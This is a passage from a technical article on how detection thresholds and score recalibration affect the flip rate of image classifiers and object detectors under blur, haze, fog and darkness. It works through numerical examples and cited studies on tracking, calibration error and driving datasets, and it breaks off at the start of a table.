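A tester can plot the flip rate against the threshold instead of reporting a single flip rate. The tester runs the model once on the original pictures and once on the altered ones, and stores all the scores. A short program then counts flips at thresholds of 0.01, 0.02 and so on, without running the model again. The plot should also include recall and the false-positive rate at each threshold, for both the original and the altered pictures. Readers can then see that the flip rate vanishes near 0, where the false-positive rate is uselessly high, and near 1, where recall is uselessly low.

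A picture whose score goes from 0.70 to 0.62 flips at every threshold in between, which is 8% of the range from 0 to 1. The flip rate averaged over all thresholds therefore equals the average size of the score change across pictures. In the invented example, that average is 5% for darkening, provided no clean score is below 0.05. Moving the threshold to a point with fewer flips only places it where few pictures score, and does not make the scores steadier.

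The average is not a fair way to compare two models, because their scores may be on different scales. *Towards Stable 3D Object Detection* (2024) notes that dividing all of a detector's scores by a constant leaves its detections equally good but shrinks every difference between scores. Recalibrating the scores moves the curve in a similar way.

Some changes to a picture make a detector miss objects entirely instead of slightly lowering their scores. *ContextShift* (2026) tested detectors on objects placed in unusual surroundings. Objects that a detector still found kept nearly the same high scores, but for many others it produced no box that overlapped the object enough, which counts as a score of zero. Lowering the threshold recovered only some of the misses. An object whose score falls from 0.85 to 0 flips at every threshold up to 0.85, so the density estimate is useless here, and the flip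 curve would be nearly flat over a wide range. Such a curve means that moving the threshold will not help much and that the model or its training has to change.

A flat line can also mislead when the horizontal axis shows the strength of the change. *Concepts of Robustness in Computer Vision*, part of the documentation for the open-source image-model testing toolkit NRTK, explains that a plateau may mark the point where the model has already lost the critical information, so further damage makes no difference. For example, if a detector misses everyone in moderate fog, its predictions will not flip when the fog thickens.

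### Person detectors in haze and out of focus

When altering an image makes a detector miss a person, one can measure how far the threshold would have to fall for it to detect that person again. *Putting Image Manipulations in Context* (Pezzementi, Tabor and colleagues, 2018) took this approach, running several of the leading person detectors of the time on original pictures and altered copies. Some of the alterations were standard, but the team also built two new ones, haze and defocus, that take into account how far away each part of the scene is. They obtained the distances from stereo images, which are taken by two cameras side by side.

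Distance matters because haze hides far objects more than near ones. The usual formula for this, the Koschmieder model, is

x′ = x · exp(−β · d) + A · (1 − exp(−β · d))

where x is the original pixel, d its distance from the camera, A the brightness of the haze and β its thickness. With β = 0.01 per metre, a person 10 metres away keeps 90% of their own light, and one 100 metres away keeps 37%. A program that spreads the same haze over the whole picture treats both alike. This shortcut is still common: NRTK's *Haze Simulation Module* accepts a map of distances but assumes a uniform distance if the tester doesn't supply one.

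Defocus also varies with distance. For a lens focused at distance d₀, the blur of an object at distance d grows roughly in proportion to |1/d − 1/d₀|. If the camera focuses at 10 metres, a person at 5 metres is as blurred as the horizon, while a person at 10 metres stays sharp. Gaussian blur can't reproduce this because it smears everything by the same amount.

Pezzementi and colleagues found cases, with both the standard and the distance-based changes, in which a detector's performance collapsed although a person could barely see the change. In some cases they could predict a detector's performance under the distance-based changes without distance data, so a tester who has only ordinary photographs can still do some useful screening.

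The most extreme examples in *Putting image manipulations in context* came from a detector called MS-CNN under moderate blur and haze. The team took the score of the box around the person before and after the change, and calculated how many false positives per image the detector would produce on average with its threshold set at each score. In the worst pictures, this number rose by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000.

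Suppose, as an invented example, that the detector could find the person in the clean picture with a threshold that allows only one false positive per 10,000 images. After the change, finding the same person would require a threshold that allows between 0.1 and 10 false positives per image. For a camera that takes 30 pictures a second, that is between 3 and 300 false alarms per second.

Pezzementi and colleagues picked these pictures because they showed the largest change, so the pictures don't show how often a detector fails this badly. MS-CNN is also an old detector. The method is still valuable because a plain count would register one flip for each of these people, the same as for someone whom a slightly lower threshold would recover. Expressing the drop in score as false positives per image distinguishes the two cases. It also makes detectors with different score scales comparable, since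 stretching the scores does not change how many false boxes score higher than the person.

### What counts as a flip when a model draws boxes

A classifier gives one answer per picture, but a detector returns a list of boxes. Before anyone can count flips, they have to decide which boxes in the two lists belong to the same object. The usual criterion is the overlap of two boxes: the area they share, divided by the area that at least one of them covers. *Robustness Analysis of Pedestrian Detectors for Surveillance* (2018), for example, requires more than 50% and lets each labelled person match only one box. After matching, three things can happen to an object between the original and the altered picture:

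- its label changes, for instance from "pedestrian" to "cyclist";
- the detector no longer reports a box there (a lost box);
- the detector reports a box where it reported none before (a gained box).

The matching rule can create flips. If a box 20 pixels wide shifts seven pixels sideways, its overlap with its original position falls to 48%. A strict count then records one lost box and one gained box, although the detector still reports the person with the same score.

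The choice of denominator matters as well. A flip rate per labelled object leaves out gained boxes on empty background. A rate per image, which counts an image as flipped if anything in it changed, grows with the number of objects in the scene. Zhang and Wang (2016), in *On The Stability of Video Detection and Tracking*, used a rate per object for video. Their fragment error is

fragment error = (1 / N) × sum over objects of (status changes / (frames − 1))

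where N is the number of objects and a status change is a switch from detected to missed or back. A pedestrian who is visible for 11 frames and drops out for one frame in the middle has two status changes in ten steps, an error of 0.2. The error is lowest for an object that the detector always finds or never finds, so it shares the weakness of every flip rate. Zhang and Wang got round this by plotting the error against recall while they varied the threshold, and taking the area under the curve. Together with two measures of how much the boxes jitter, the fragment error had only a low correlation with accuracy.

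Khandal and Vidyarthi (2021), in *Exploring Credibility Scoring Metrics of Perception Systems for Autonomous Driving*, applied ImageNet-P's flip probability to YOLOv3, a 2018 detector that they trained on driving pictures. They made series of copies of each picture with blur or noise at strengths from 0 to 5 and compared neighbouring copies.

| Change | Flip probability | Share of predictions that were wrong | Average score |
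|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.141 | 0.953 |
| Noise | 0.0039 | 0.252 | 0.922 |
| Blur | 0.1835 | 0.265 | 0.887 |
| Noise and blur | 0.1842 | 0.269 | 0.858 |

The overall flip rate of 0.1842 means the answer changed in about 18 of 100 comparisons, and blur caused nearly all of these changes. The zero in the first row is expected, because a program without random steps always gives the same answer to the same picture.

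Noise raised the share of wrong predictions almost as much as blur did, yet its flip probability is 47 times lower. The most likely reason is that the two columns count different things. Khandal and Vidyarthi describe flips as changes of the class label, whereas their error also includes missed objects and detections of objects that weren't there. If noise mainly made boxes disappear or appear, it would raise the error without changing the labels. A flip rate based on labels doesn't count lost boxes, which are usually more dangerous than wrong labels in a person detector, since a car can still slow down for a pedestrian it has classified as a cyclist.

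Khandal and Vidyarthi suggest using a higher score threshold to avoid wrong labels, and requiring higher scores in bad weather for the car to keep control. This is a cautious rule for handing control back to the driver, but it would do harm if used for deciding which objects to report, because fog also lowers the scores of real people and a higher threshold would make the detector miss more of them.

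### Why average precision hides the threshold

Researchers usually rate detectors by average precision (AP). Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct. Lowering the threshold step by step gives a curve of precision against recall, and AP is the area under this curve. mAP is the mean AP over all classes.

AP depends only on the order of the scores. In the invented example, darkening lowers every score by 0.05, so the order and AP stay the same, but recall at a threshold of 0.5 falls by 4.5 points. Tests of pedestrian detectors often use another summary, the log-average miss rate, which averages the share of missed people at nine settings, from 0.01 to 1 false positive per image. Like AP, it covers a range of thresholds, while a working system uses only one.

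That system needs a threshold because detectors return many boxes, most of them with low scores, as *One Metric to Measure them All* (2020) notes. Its predecessor, *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (2018), proposed an error measure that combines missed objects, false positives and badly placed boxes, and chose the threshold for each class that minimizes this error. In a simple video detector, separate thresholds for each class gave higher accuracy than a single shared one. But the best threshold for one set of images may work poorly on another.

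Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, measured how poor. They took YOLOv8x, a detector that had learned from general photographs, and changed nothing except the threshold. Their aim was to miss at most 20% of objects on average. For each kind of weather they took some labelled pictures and chose the highest threshold that satisfies

n / (n + 1) × (average share missed) + 1 / (n + 1) ≤ 0.20

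where n is the number of pictures. The extra terms are a safety allowance for small samples. With 100 pictures, the detector may miss 19.2% of objects in the sample instead of 20%.

On BDD100K, a collection of American dashcam videos, the detector missed 28 to 36% of objects at night with a threshold that met the target on clear days. Lowering the threshold brought the misses back to 20% but produced 43 to 117 false positives per image. On DAWN, a set of about 1,000 traffic pictures in fog, rain, snow and sand, using a separate threshold for each condition kept the misses just below 20%, with 1.6 to 6.2 false positives per image. With one common threshold, the detector missed 25% in fog. A flip test at the clear-day threshold would therefore use a setting at which the detector already misses too many objects at night.

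Taylor and colleagues also propose choosing the threshold by cost. Suppose a missed object is λ times as bad as a false alarm, and a box has probability p of being real. Keeping the box has an expected cost of 1 − p, and dropping it costs λ · p. Keeping it is the better choice if

p ≥ 1 / (1 + λ)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the system should report every box with a probability of at least 0.1. The probabilities must match reality for this to work, so a separate small model estimates p instead of using the detector's raw score. Treating misses as worse than false alarms lowers the threshold into the range where detectors produce most of their boxes. By the density rule, flips should be frequent there, and many will probably involve patches of background that are reported only some of the time. In a car, each of these reports can cause needless braking.

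According to *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), autonomous driving has no standard way to find the point at which detection in worsening weather falls below the required level of safety.

### One threshold to start, a lower one to continue

In video, a system can use earlier frames to make its predictions more stable. For example, it can require a high score to start reporting an object and a lower score to keep reporting it. A thermostat that turns the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21 similarly avoids constant switching.

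Suppose a person's scores in seven frames are 0.62, 0.57, 0.63, 0.48, 0.61, 0.45 and 0.64. With a single threshold of 0.6, the system reports the person in every other frame and flips six times. If it instead requires 0.6 to start reporting the person and 0.4 to continue, it reports the person in all seven frames. It would stop only if the score fell below 0.4, and would start again only when the score got back to 0.6.

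Compared with a single threshold of 0.4, the system reacts later. If a person's scores climb through 0.42, 0.47, 0.53, 0.58 and 0.62, the system first reports the person in the fifth frame instead of the first. At ten frames per second, this is a delay of 0.4 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels between five and six metres. Compared with a single threshold of 0.6, the system reacts equally fast but produces more false positives, because a shadow that scores 0.62 once stays in the reports until its score drops below 0.4.

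Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *ByteTrack*, tested this idea in a tracker, a program that links the boxes of successive frames into paths. In each frame, the tracker does the following:

1. It splits the detector's boxes into high and low scores, by default at 0.6.
2. It predicts where each known object should be now and matches the high-scoring boxes to these positions.
3. It tries to match the remaining objects to low-scoring boxes that overlap the predicted position.
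4. It discards the low-scoring boxes that match nothing, and starts new paths only from high-scoring ones.

In the ByteTrack paper's example, a person disappears behind others and the detector's score falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and then to 0.1. A tracker with a fixed threshold of 0.5 loses the person in the second frame. ByteTrack keeps tracking the person because the low-scoring boxes lie where it predicts the person will be. It rejects a low-scoring box on the background because that box matches no existing path.

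On MOT17, a set of street videos with pedestrians, Zhang and colleagues compared ByteTrack, which keeps some low-scoring boxes, with SORT, a simple tracker that discards them. ByteTrack raised the usual tracking score, which deducts misses, false positives and identity mix-ups, from 74.6 to 76.6, and reduced the number of mix-ups from 291 to 159. Real people clearly outnumbered false alarms among the low-scoring boxes it accepted. ByteTrack's results also varied less than SORT's as the threshold moved from 0.2 to 0.8.

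On BDD100K, the tracking score rose from 30.9 to 39.4, but identity mix-ups almost tripled, from 10,067 to 27,902. The camera moves with the car and the labelled frames are far apart, so an object's last position doesn't predict its next one well. When the tracker also compared the objects' appearance, mix-ups fell to 9,140. The safety of a low threshold for continuing a track therefore depends on the rule that matches weak boxes to objects.

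*ByteTraX* (2026), which tunes ByteTrack's thresholds, still describes throwing away correct boxes with low scores as a bottleneck in trackers.

### Agreement over several frames

The other common remedy is to require agreement between frames, for example to report a person only if the detector found one in at least two of the last three. Suppose the detector finds a person who is present in 90% of frames, and raises a false alarm at a given spot in 5% of frames. If every frame is an independent trial, the chance of at least two hits in three is

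3 × 0.9² × 0.1 + 0.9³ = 0.972

for the real person and 0.007 for the false alarm. The rule finds more people and raises fewer false alarms, and the price appears to be only a short delay, since the system can't report a new person before the second frame. Stricter rules take longer. Waiting for three hits in a row takes 3.7 frames on average, compared with 1.1 for a single hit. At ten frames per second and 100 km/h, the difference is about seven metres of road.

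But the frames are not independent. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) argues that whether a detector finds an object depends mostly on lasting features of the object and its surroundings, and shows a car that a detector followed for some time, lost for three time steps, then found again. In the extreme case, the detector finds the same 90% of people in every frame and never finds the other 10%. The rule then still finds 90%, and a poster that resembles a person raises a false alarm as often as before. Agreement between frames helps against sensor noise, which differs in each frame, but does little against darkness, haze or a dirty lens, which affect every frame in the same way.

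Hosoya, Suganuma and Okatani (2019), in *Analysis and a Solution of Momentarily Missed Detection for Anchor-based Object Detectors*, studied one-frame flicker by searching 73 videos for objects whose score dipped in one frame while the frames before and after scored at least 0.5. They found such dips in a few percent of about 8,000 cases. Some 60 to 70% had a visible cause, such as motion blur or another object in the way. Another 20 to 30% came from the detector's design. These detectors start from a grid of preset boxes, called anchors, and adjust the nearest one to fit the object. When an object moves from one anchor's range to the next, neither anchor gives it a high score. To confirm this, Hosoya and colleagues resized single pictures in steps of 2%, and the score fell at the size where the anchors changed over. Training the detector with a gradual transition between suitable and unsuitable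 anchors removed most of the dips caused by anchors. The dips are so rare that removing them hardly changes mAP.

Many newer detectors don't use anchors but still flicker. Taherin, Cano and colleagues (2026), in *Albireo*, ran three recent ones on 200 dashcam clips with a threshold of 0.5. In 56 to 61% of the frames the detector processed, at least one tracked object had no matching box. These percentages overstate how often any single object flickers, because a busy street has many objects per frame and some of them really are hidden.

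Requiring several hits before reporting an object can make flicker worse. If the system drops an object after one miss and needs three hits to accept it again, a single miss removes the object from the output for three frames, the missed one and the two that follow.

Taherin and colleagues avoid this by continuing to report an object at its predicted position for up to two frames after its last real match, provided that match scored at least 0.5. This raised AP (for boxes that overlap by at least 50%) from 0.577 to 0.617. Most of the gain makes up for accuracy the program loses by skipping some frames to save energy, since running the detector on every frame gave 0.609. Extending the limit to five or eight frames lowered accuracy in early trials, because boxes remained after the objects had moved on. The clips have five frames per second, so two frames last 0.4 seconds.

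The danger of a gap in detection depends on its length, which the flip rate does not measure. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) analyzes a safety case in which a car approaches a stopped vehicle. The tracker drops the vehicle after nine consecutive missed frames, and five more misses lead to a crash. If the detector found the vehicle in every second frame, it would have the highest possible flip rate, but the tracker would never drop the vehicle. A detector that found the vehicle at first and then missed it in 14 consecutive frames would flip only once before the crash.

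## What recalibrating the scores does to flips

Engineers can also leave the threshold alone and change the scores. They often do this after training, because many neural networks give scores that are too high. Without changing the network, they use labelled pictures it did not train on to fit a small formula that adjusts each score to be closer to the share of answers with that score that are right. The common formulas do not make the network's answers any steadier under blur or noise, but they can change the measured flip rate if engineers don't adjust the threshold to match.

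### How far the scores are off

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts the answers into bins by score, for example 0.8 to 0.9, and compares the average score in each bin with the share of right answers:

ECE = sum over bins of (answers in the bin / all answers) × |share right in the bin − average score in the bin|

Suppose a model gives 100 answers. Sixty have an average score of 0.90, and 48 of them (80%) are right. The other 40 have an average score of 0.60, and 26 of them (65%) are right. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08, or 8%.

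Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found ECE values between 4 and 10% for most of the networks they tested. A 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.5% on CIFAR-100, a set of small photos in 100 classes, because its scores were much higher than its accuracy. An old five-layer design had an ECE of 4.9%, although it made more mistakes.

ECE values from different studies are hard to compare because they depend on how the predictions are binned. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) showed that the more accurate variants of a network can look better or worse calibrated than the less accurate ones, depending on the number of bins. With many bins, each holds few predictions, so chance differences between confidence and accuracy inflate the ECE.

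### Temperature scaling and Platt scaling

Temperature scaling divides all logits by the same positive number T before softmax:

score of class j = exp(logit of j / T) / sum of exp(logit / T) over all classes

A T above 1 brings the scores closer together. With T = 2, the logits 4.0 for "cat", 3.2 for "fox" and 1.0 for "dog" give "cat" a score of 0.53 instead of 0.67. Engineers choose the T that minimises

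−(1/n) × sum of log(score of the correct class)

over n labelled pictures. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that there is exactly one best T if the network gets at least one of these pictures wrong. If it gets them all right, the fit pushes T towards 0 and the top scores towards 1, which is dangerous when the set is small. One safeguard is to forbid values of T below 1.

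Temperature scaling calibrates models very well on images like those used to fit it. In tests by Guo and colleagues, it cut the ECE of the 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3%, and that of a 152-layer network on ImageNet from 5.5% to 1.9%.

Platt scaling is the older method for yes/no decisions. It fits two numbers, a and b:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a · logit + b)))

Setting b = 0 and a = 1/T gives temperature scaling. A third method, isotonic regression, fits a step function that never decreases as the raw score rises.

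### Why the flips stay

Temperature scaling divides all logits by the same positive number, which doesn't change their order. Each picture, original or altered, keeps the same highest-scoring class as before scaling. Scaling therefore doesn't add or remove highest-score flips, so it leaves a classifier's mean flip rate on ImageNet-P unchanged.

More flexible formulas can change which class wins. Matrix scaling, for example, replaces each logit with a weighted sum of all the logits plus a constant. Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only method of this linear kind that never changes the winner. The extra flexibility can also make calibration worse. For the 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, matrix scaling has to learn more than 10,000 numbers from 5,000 pictures, and it raised the ECE from 16.5% to 25.5%.

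For a yes/no decision, let g be any strictly increasing function that turns the old score s into the new one. Then

s ≥ t exactly when g(s) ≥ g(t)

If the engineer moves the threshold from t to g(t), the system makes the same decision on every picture, original or altered, so the flip rate, recall and false-positive rate don't change. This holds for temperature scaling, and for Platt scaling with a positive a.

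Isotonic regression is not strictly increasing, because it gives all raw scores on the same step of its fitted function the same new score. If 0.72 and 0.78 both become 0.70, no new threshold can separate them as a threshold of 0.75 did.

The argument also fails for a classifier with three or more classes that accepts an answer only if the top score is high enough, because the new top score depends on how the remaining score is divided among the other classes. Suppose the original picture has scores of 0.62, 0.19 and 0.19, and the altered one has 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01. A threshold of 0.61 accepts the original and rejects the altered one. With T = 2, the top scores become 0.47 and 0.52, so no threshold can accept the original and reject the altered one.

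### When nobody moves the threshold

A yes/no model might give a logit of 2.0 for the original picture and 1.2 for the altered one. The raw scores are 0.88 and 0.77. With T = 2, the logits become 1.0 and 0.6, and the scores become 0.73 and 0.65.

| Scores | Threshold | Original picture | Altered picture | Flip? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.8 | 0.88, accepted | 0.77, rejected | yes |
| Recalibrated | 0.8 | 0.73, rejected | 0.65, rejected | no |
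| Recalibrated | 0.667 | 0.73, accepted | 0.65, rejected | yes |
| Raw | 0.7 | 0.88, accepted | 0.77, accepted | no |
| Recalibrated | 0.7 | 0.73, accepted | 0.65, rejected | yes |

At a threshold of 0.8, the flip disappears after recalibration only because the system now rejects both pictures. It returns at the matching threshold, which is 0.667 because T = 2 takes the square root of the odds, turning 4 to 1 (a score of 0.8) into 2 to 1. If the threshold stays at 0.7, recalibration creates a flip that wasn't there before.

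Keeping the threshold at 0.8 after recalibration is the same as raising it to 0.94 on the raw scores. By the density rule for flips, the new flip rate depends on how many pictures have raw scores near 0.94, so it may rise or fall. A report that calibration made a detector steadier should therefore also give the detector's recall before and after. Only a threshold of 0.5 is unaffected by temperature scaling, because it corresponds to a logit of 0, which stays 0 after division by T. Platt scaling moves even this point unless b is 0.

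There is still a good reason to recalibrate, because cost rules like the one that Taylor and colleagues use need true probabilities.

### Calibration fitted on clean pictures

Guo and colleagues assumed that the pictures used for the fit and those classified later come from the same source. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested what happens when they don't. They fitted the temperature on clean pictures, then applied 16 types of corruption, such as blur and noise, to each test set at five strengths, making 80 corrupted versions. They used a 20-layer network for CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one for ImageNet.

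The table gives the median and upper quartile of the expected calibration error (ECE), in percent, across the damaged versions.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recalibration | 12.7 | 28.8 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| Dropout | 3.4 | 17.4 | 4.3 | 10.9 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 3.7 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

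Temperature scaling helped, but on a quarter of the damaged CIFAR-10 versions the scores were still off by 18 points or more. On clean CIFAR-10 pictures, Guo and colleagues had brought the error of similar networks below 1%. A single T corrects for the overconfidence on clean pictures, so the correction is too small when damage lowers accuracy faster than it lowers the scores.

The other two methods average several sets of scores. Dropout runs the same network many times with random parts switched off, and the ensemble uses ten separately trained networks. Averaging can change which class has the highest score, so these methods, unlike temperature scaling, can also change the highest-score flips.

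Minderer and colleagues compared 180 models and were more optimistic. As the damage grew, calibration deteriorated more slowly in two newer families, Vision Transformers and MLP-Mixers, than in older ones. Larger models were slightly worse calibrated than smaller ones on clean pictures but usually better on badly damaged ones. Models that were well calibrated on ImageNet also tended to be well calibrated on unfamiliar pictures. Ovadia and colleagues had found no such link, but they compared ways of treating the same network rather than different networks. Together, the two studies suggest that the choice of network matters more than the choice of recalibration formula.

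Even a network from a good family can become poorly calibrated on corrupted images. In *Quantile-Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration*, Chakraborty, Fillioux and colleagues (2026) fitted several calibration methods to a Vision Transformer on clean CIFAR-100 images and applied them unchanged to 15 types of corruption. The network's ECE rose steeply under corruption.

| Strength of corruption | No recalibration | Temperature scaling | Isotonic regression | Quantile-adaptive scaling |
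|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 2.3 |
| 1 | 15.7 | 13.9 | 13.8 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 22.6 | 19.9 | 15.6 | 5.4 |
| 5 | 33.0 | 29.3 | 20.6 | 9.9 |

The last column is their own method, which gives each picture its own temperature:

T = a · (1 − q) + b

Here q is the share of the clean calibration pictures whose score is no higher than this picture's, and a and b are positive numbers fitted once. Pictures with low scores get a high temperature. At the greatest strength, the error is about a third of temperature scaling's. But the method divides each picture's logits by a positive number, so the winning class never changes. The ECE fell from 33% to 10%, and all the highest-score flips remained.

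*Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026), a study of satellite pictures, reports the most discouraging results. It tested 16 pre-trained networks, each with a small new last layer, under simulated cloud and other disturbances. On two sets of colour pictures, the ECE was about 2% without cloud. At the third level of cloud, it was 44% for networks pre-trained on satellite images and 25% for those pre-trained on everyday photographs. Neither temperature scaling nor ensembles made up for this. A more elaborate last layer roughly halved the ECE under heavy cloud but tripled it on clear pictures.

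When the system could reject answers with low scores, it still accepted nearly every answer under the heaviest cloud, although only 15% were right. If it also accepted most answers on clear pictures, counting changes between accepting and rejecting would show few flips under that cloud.

The networks' ranking on clear pictures was a poor predictor of their ranking at the third level of disturbance, which seems to contradict Minderer and colleagues. The 16 networks were almost equal on clear pictures, though, so small differences could easily reorder them. Cloud can also hide the ground completely, so that no network can recognise what is below it.

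### Detectors in fog and darkness

*Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detectors used on unfamiliar kinds of pictures, reports that detectors' scores may be too high or too low on such pictures, and that the error can differ by class, object size and part of the image.

On BDD100K, which supplied the training pictures, the probabilities from Taylor and colleagues' small extra model were off by only 0.11 percentage points on average. But in DAWN's fog pictures, 17% of the boxes with an estimated probability of about 9% were real. A system that drops boxes below 10% would therefore have lost more real objects than its designers expected.

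Detectors often fail in new surroundings by missing objects. Taylor and colleagues cite an experiment by Oksuz and colleagues (2023), who chose a detector's thresholds on familiar driving pictures and then tested it on pictures from another collection. It missed 58% of the objects, while only 13% of its reported boxes were wrong.

Recalibration takes little compute and often works better than more complicated methods. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026) reports that Kuzucu and colleagues tested isotonic regression on COCO, a large set of everyday photographs, and got a calibration error more than 7 points lower than that of a detector trained specifically for good calibration. On street scenes with artificial fog, isotonic regression cut the error from 18.5 to 10.0, but the fog still made the detector place its boxes less accurately.

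A threshold chosen on clean pictures thus gives the intended recall and false-positive rate only on similar pictures. Blur usually lowers the scores of real people, so recall falls. Darkness can do the same, or it can add false positives while recall stays high, as in *Radar Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking* (2026). The system in that paper uses the camera to confirm obstacles that radar has reported, with a fixed threshold of 0.025. In two sets of daytime recordings, 77% and 78% of the confirmed obstacles were real. In the evening set only 27% were, because street lamps and reflections produced extra edges in the picture. The system found practically every real obstacle in all three sets. The 27% is only a rough guide to the false-positive rate, because the evening set was small (92 cases) and the share also depends on how many real obstacles it contained.

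Even retraining the same design can make an old threshold useless. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) found that the highest usable threshold varied greatly between training runs of similar detectors, and concluded that engineers must set it for each detector. Comparing the flip rates of two such detectors at the same threshold is therefore a poor way to tell which is steadier.

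### One cautious threshold or several

An engineer who knows that scores drift can set a separate threshold for each condition, or a single one low enough for the worst condition.

Separate thresholds can keep the share of missed objects the same in every condition, as Taylor and colleagues showed with their 20% limit. Setting them requires labelled pictures from each condition, and rare conditions have few. With only 20 fog pictures, the safety allowance for small samples cuts the permitted share of misses from 20% to 16%, so the threshold must be lower, which produces more false positives.

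The system must also recognise the condition while running. Night is fairly easy to recognise because the clock and the camera's exposure settings help. Fog is harder. The weather estimators that Taylor and colleagues built from camera pictures alone could not isolate it. If the system mistakes fog for clear weather, it uses the higher clear-weather threshold when scores are low.

Switching between thresholds can cause flips. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 in clear weather and 0.3 in fog, and a person has a steady score of 0.4. In light mist, the weather estimate may alternate between clear and fog, so the detection appears and disappears. Waiting until the estimate has been stable for several seconds would prevent most of these flips, but it would delay the switch to the lower threshold when real fog begins.

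A single low threshold avoids both problems and keeps recall up when the weather changes unexpectedly. However, it produces more false positives on clear days and probably more flips among low-confidence boxes on the background.

Whether a single threshold or a separate one for each condition is better depends on the goal. If the number of misses must stay below a limit in every condition, a single threshold has to be low enough for the worst condition, and separate thresholds can avoid the extra false alarms this causes in the others. If the goal is the lowest weighted total of misses and false alarms, with a fixed exchange rate between them, separate thresholds hardly help. Taylor and colleagues found that separate thresholds gave a total between 0.98 and 1.03 times that of a single threshold. At night, lowering the threshold far enough to recover the missing objects adds so many false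 alarms that it is rarely worthwhile at a moderate exchange rate.

Some methods recalibrate scores separately for each box instead of for each weather condition. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026), which covers 3D object detectors, adjusts the temperature according to how much an object resembles those seen in training. Two boxes with the same raw score can then get different new scores, so this kind of recalibration can change which objects flip, whatever the threshold. The box-by-box model of Taylor and colleagues also uses properties such as a box's size and its overlap with stronger boxes. Adding more of the detector's internal outputs to that model lowered cost by only about 3% on BDD100K and almost nothing on DAWN.

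No threshold helps with objects that the detector never finds. In the tests by Taylor and colleagues, these made up 11 to 18% of all objects, even when the detector kept every box with a score of at least 0.001.

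## Do flips say more than the model's own confidence?

Thresholds and recalibration both help a system act only on answers that are likely to be right. Another way to find those answers is to alter the picture slightly, run the model again, and trust the answer less if it changes. *Confidence from Invariance to Image Transformations* (Bahat and Shakhnarovich, 2018) gives the example of two photographs with the same top score, one of which was misclassified. The misclassified photograph's scores fluctuated across altered copies, while the other's stayed fairly steady. A small program trained to spot errors from such patterns did better than earlier methods on three sets of pictures.

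Checking for flips requires another run of the model for each altered copy, whereas the confidence score comes with the original prediction. The extra runs are therefore worthwhile only if flips provide information that the score does not. Kalita and Singh compared the two in 201 evaluations, and the score usually did better.

### Six mild changes and one consistency score

To their changes of brightness, blur and noise, Kalita and Singh added a rotation by two degrees, a 10% increase in contrast, and JPEG compression at quality 75, a common setting for saving photographs. For each picture they computed three numbers:

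label stability = share of the six altered copies that get the same answer as the original

confidence deviation = average change in the top score, ignoring its sign

consistency score = ½ · label stability + ½ · (1 − confidence deviation)

Suppose a model labels a photograph "cat" with a score of 0.67. Five altered copies also get "cat", with scores of 0.70, 0.66, 0.64, 0.61 and 0.58, and a sixth gets "fox" with 0.51. The label stability is 5/6, or 0.83. The confidence deviation, which is the average change in the top score, is 0.06, so the consistency score is about 0.89. The confidence deviation doesn't depend on which class has the top score, so a picture that goes from "cat" at 0.6 to "fox" at 0.6 counts as unchanged in that half of the formula.

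The table shows how much each change altered the pixels and how many answers it flipped. The pixel change is the square root of the summed squared differences between the two versions, measured after enlarging the picture for the network. The flip rates are averages over four convolutional networks, which scan a picture with small filters.

| Change | CIFAR-10: pixel change | CIFAR-10: flip rate (%) | Retinal scans: pixel change | Retinal scans: flip rate (%) |
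|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation, 2° | 15.2 | 9.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Brightness × 1.1 | 19.1 | 2.8 | 8.3 | 3.7 |
| Noise, σ = 0.01 | 2.6 | 6.1 | 2.6 | 21.9 |
| Contrast × 1.1 | 7.6 | 2.5 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Blur, σ = 0.5 | 5.5 | 9.1 | 6.1 | 14.9 |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 9.3 | 21.7 | 0.6 | 2.3 |

On CIFAR-10, brightness changes the pixels twice as much as JPEG compression but flips an eighth as many predictions. Brightening raises all pixels together and keeps the outlines, while JPEG compression alters the fine detail, which makes up most of a 32-pixel photo. JPEG compression flips only 5.1% of predictions on the larger photos of STL-10 and 3.2% on the landscapes and buildings of Intel-Scene, where rotation flips 5.2%.

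The choice of changes therefore also affects which model looks steadiest. Kalita and Singh ranked model and dataset combinations by average consistency. The ranking from a single change agreed only loosely with the ranking from all six (a rank correlation of 0.44, where 1 means an identical order). With five changes, the correlation was 0.88.

### Which one finds the errors?

Researchers compare ways of spotting errors using the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means that every right answer ranks above every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

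For example, three right answers with scores of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60 and two wrong ones with scores of 0.70 and 0.50 make six right-wrong pairs. The right answer has the higher score in every pair except 0.60 against 0.70, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, which temperature scaling hardly changes. In Kalita and Singh's main test, temperature scaling left the AUROC of the top score at 0.876.

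The table gives the AUROC for telling right from wrong answers on unaltered pictures.

| Models | Top score | Margin | Consistency score | Label stability alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
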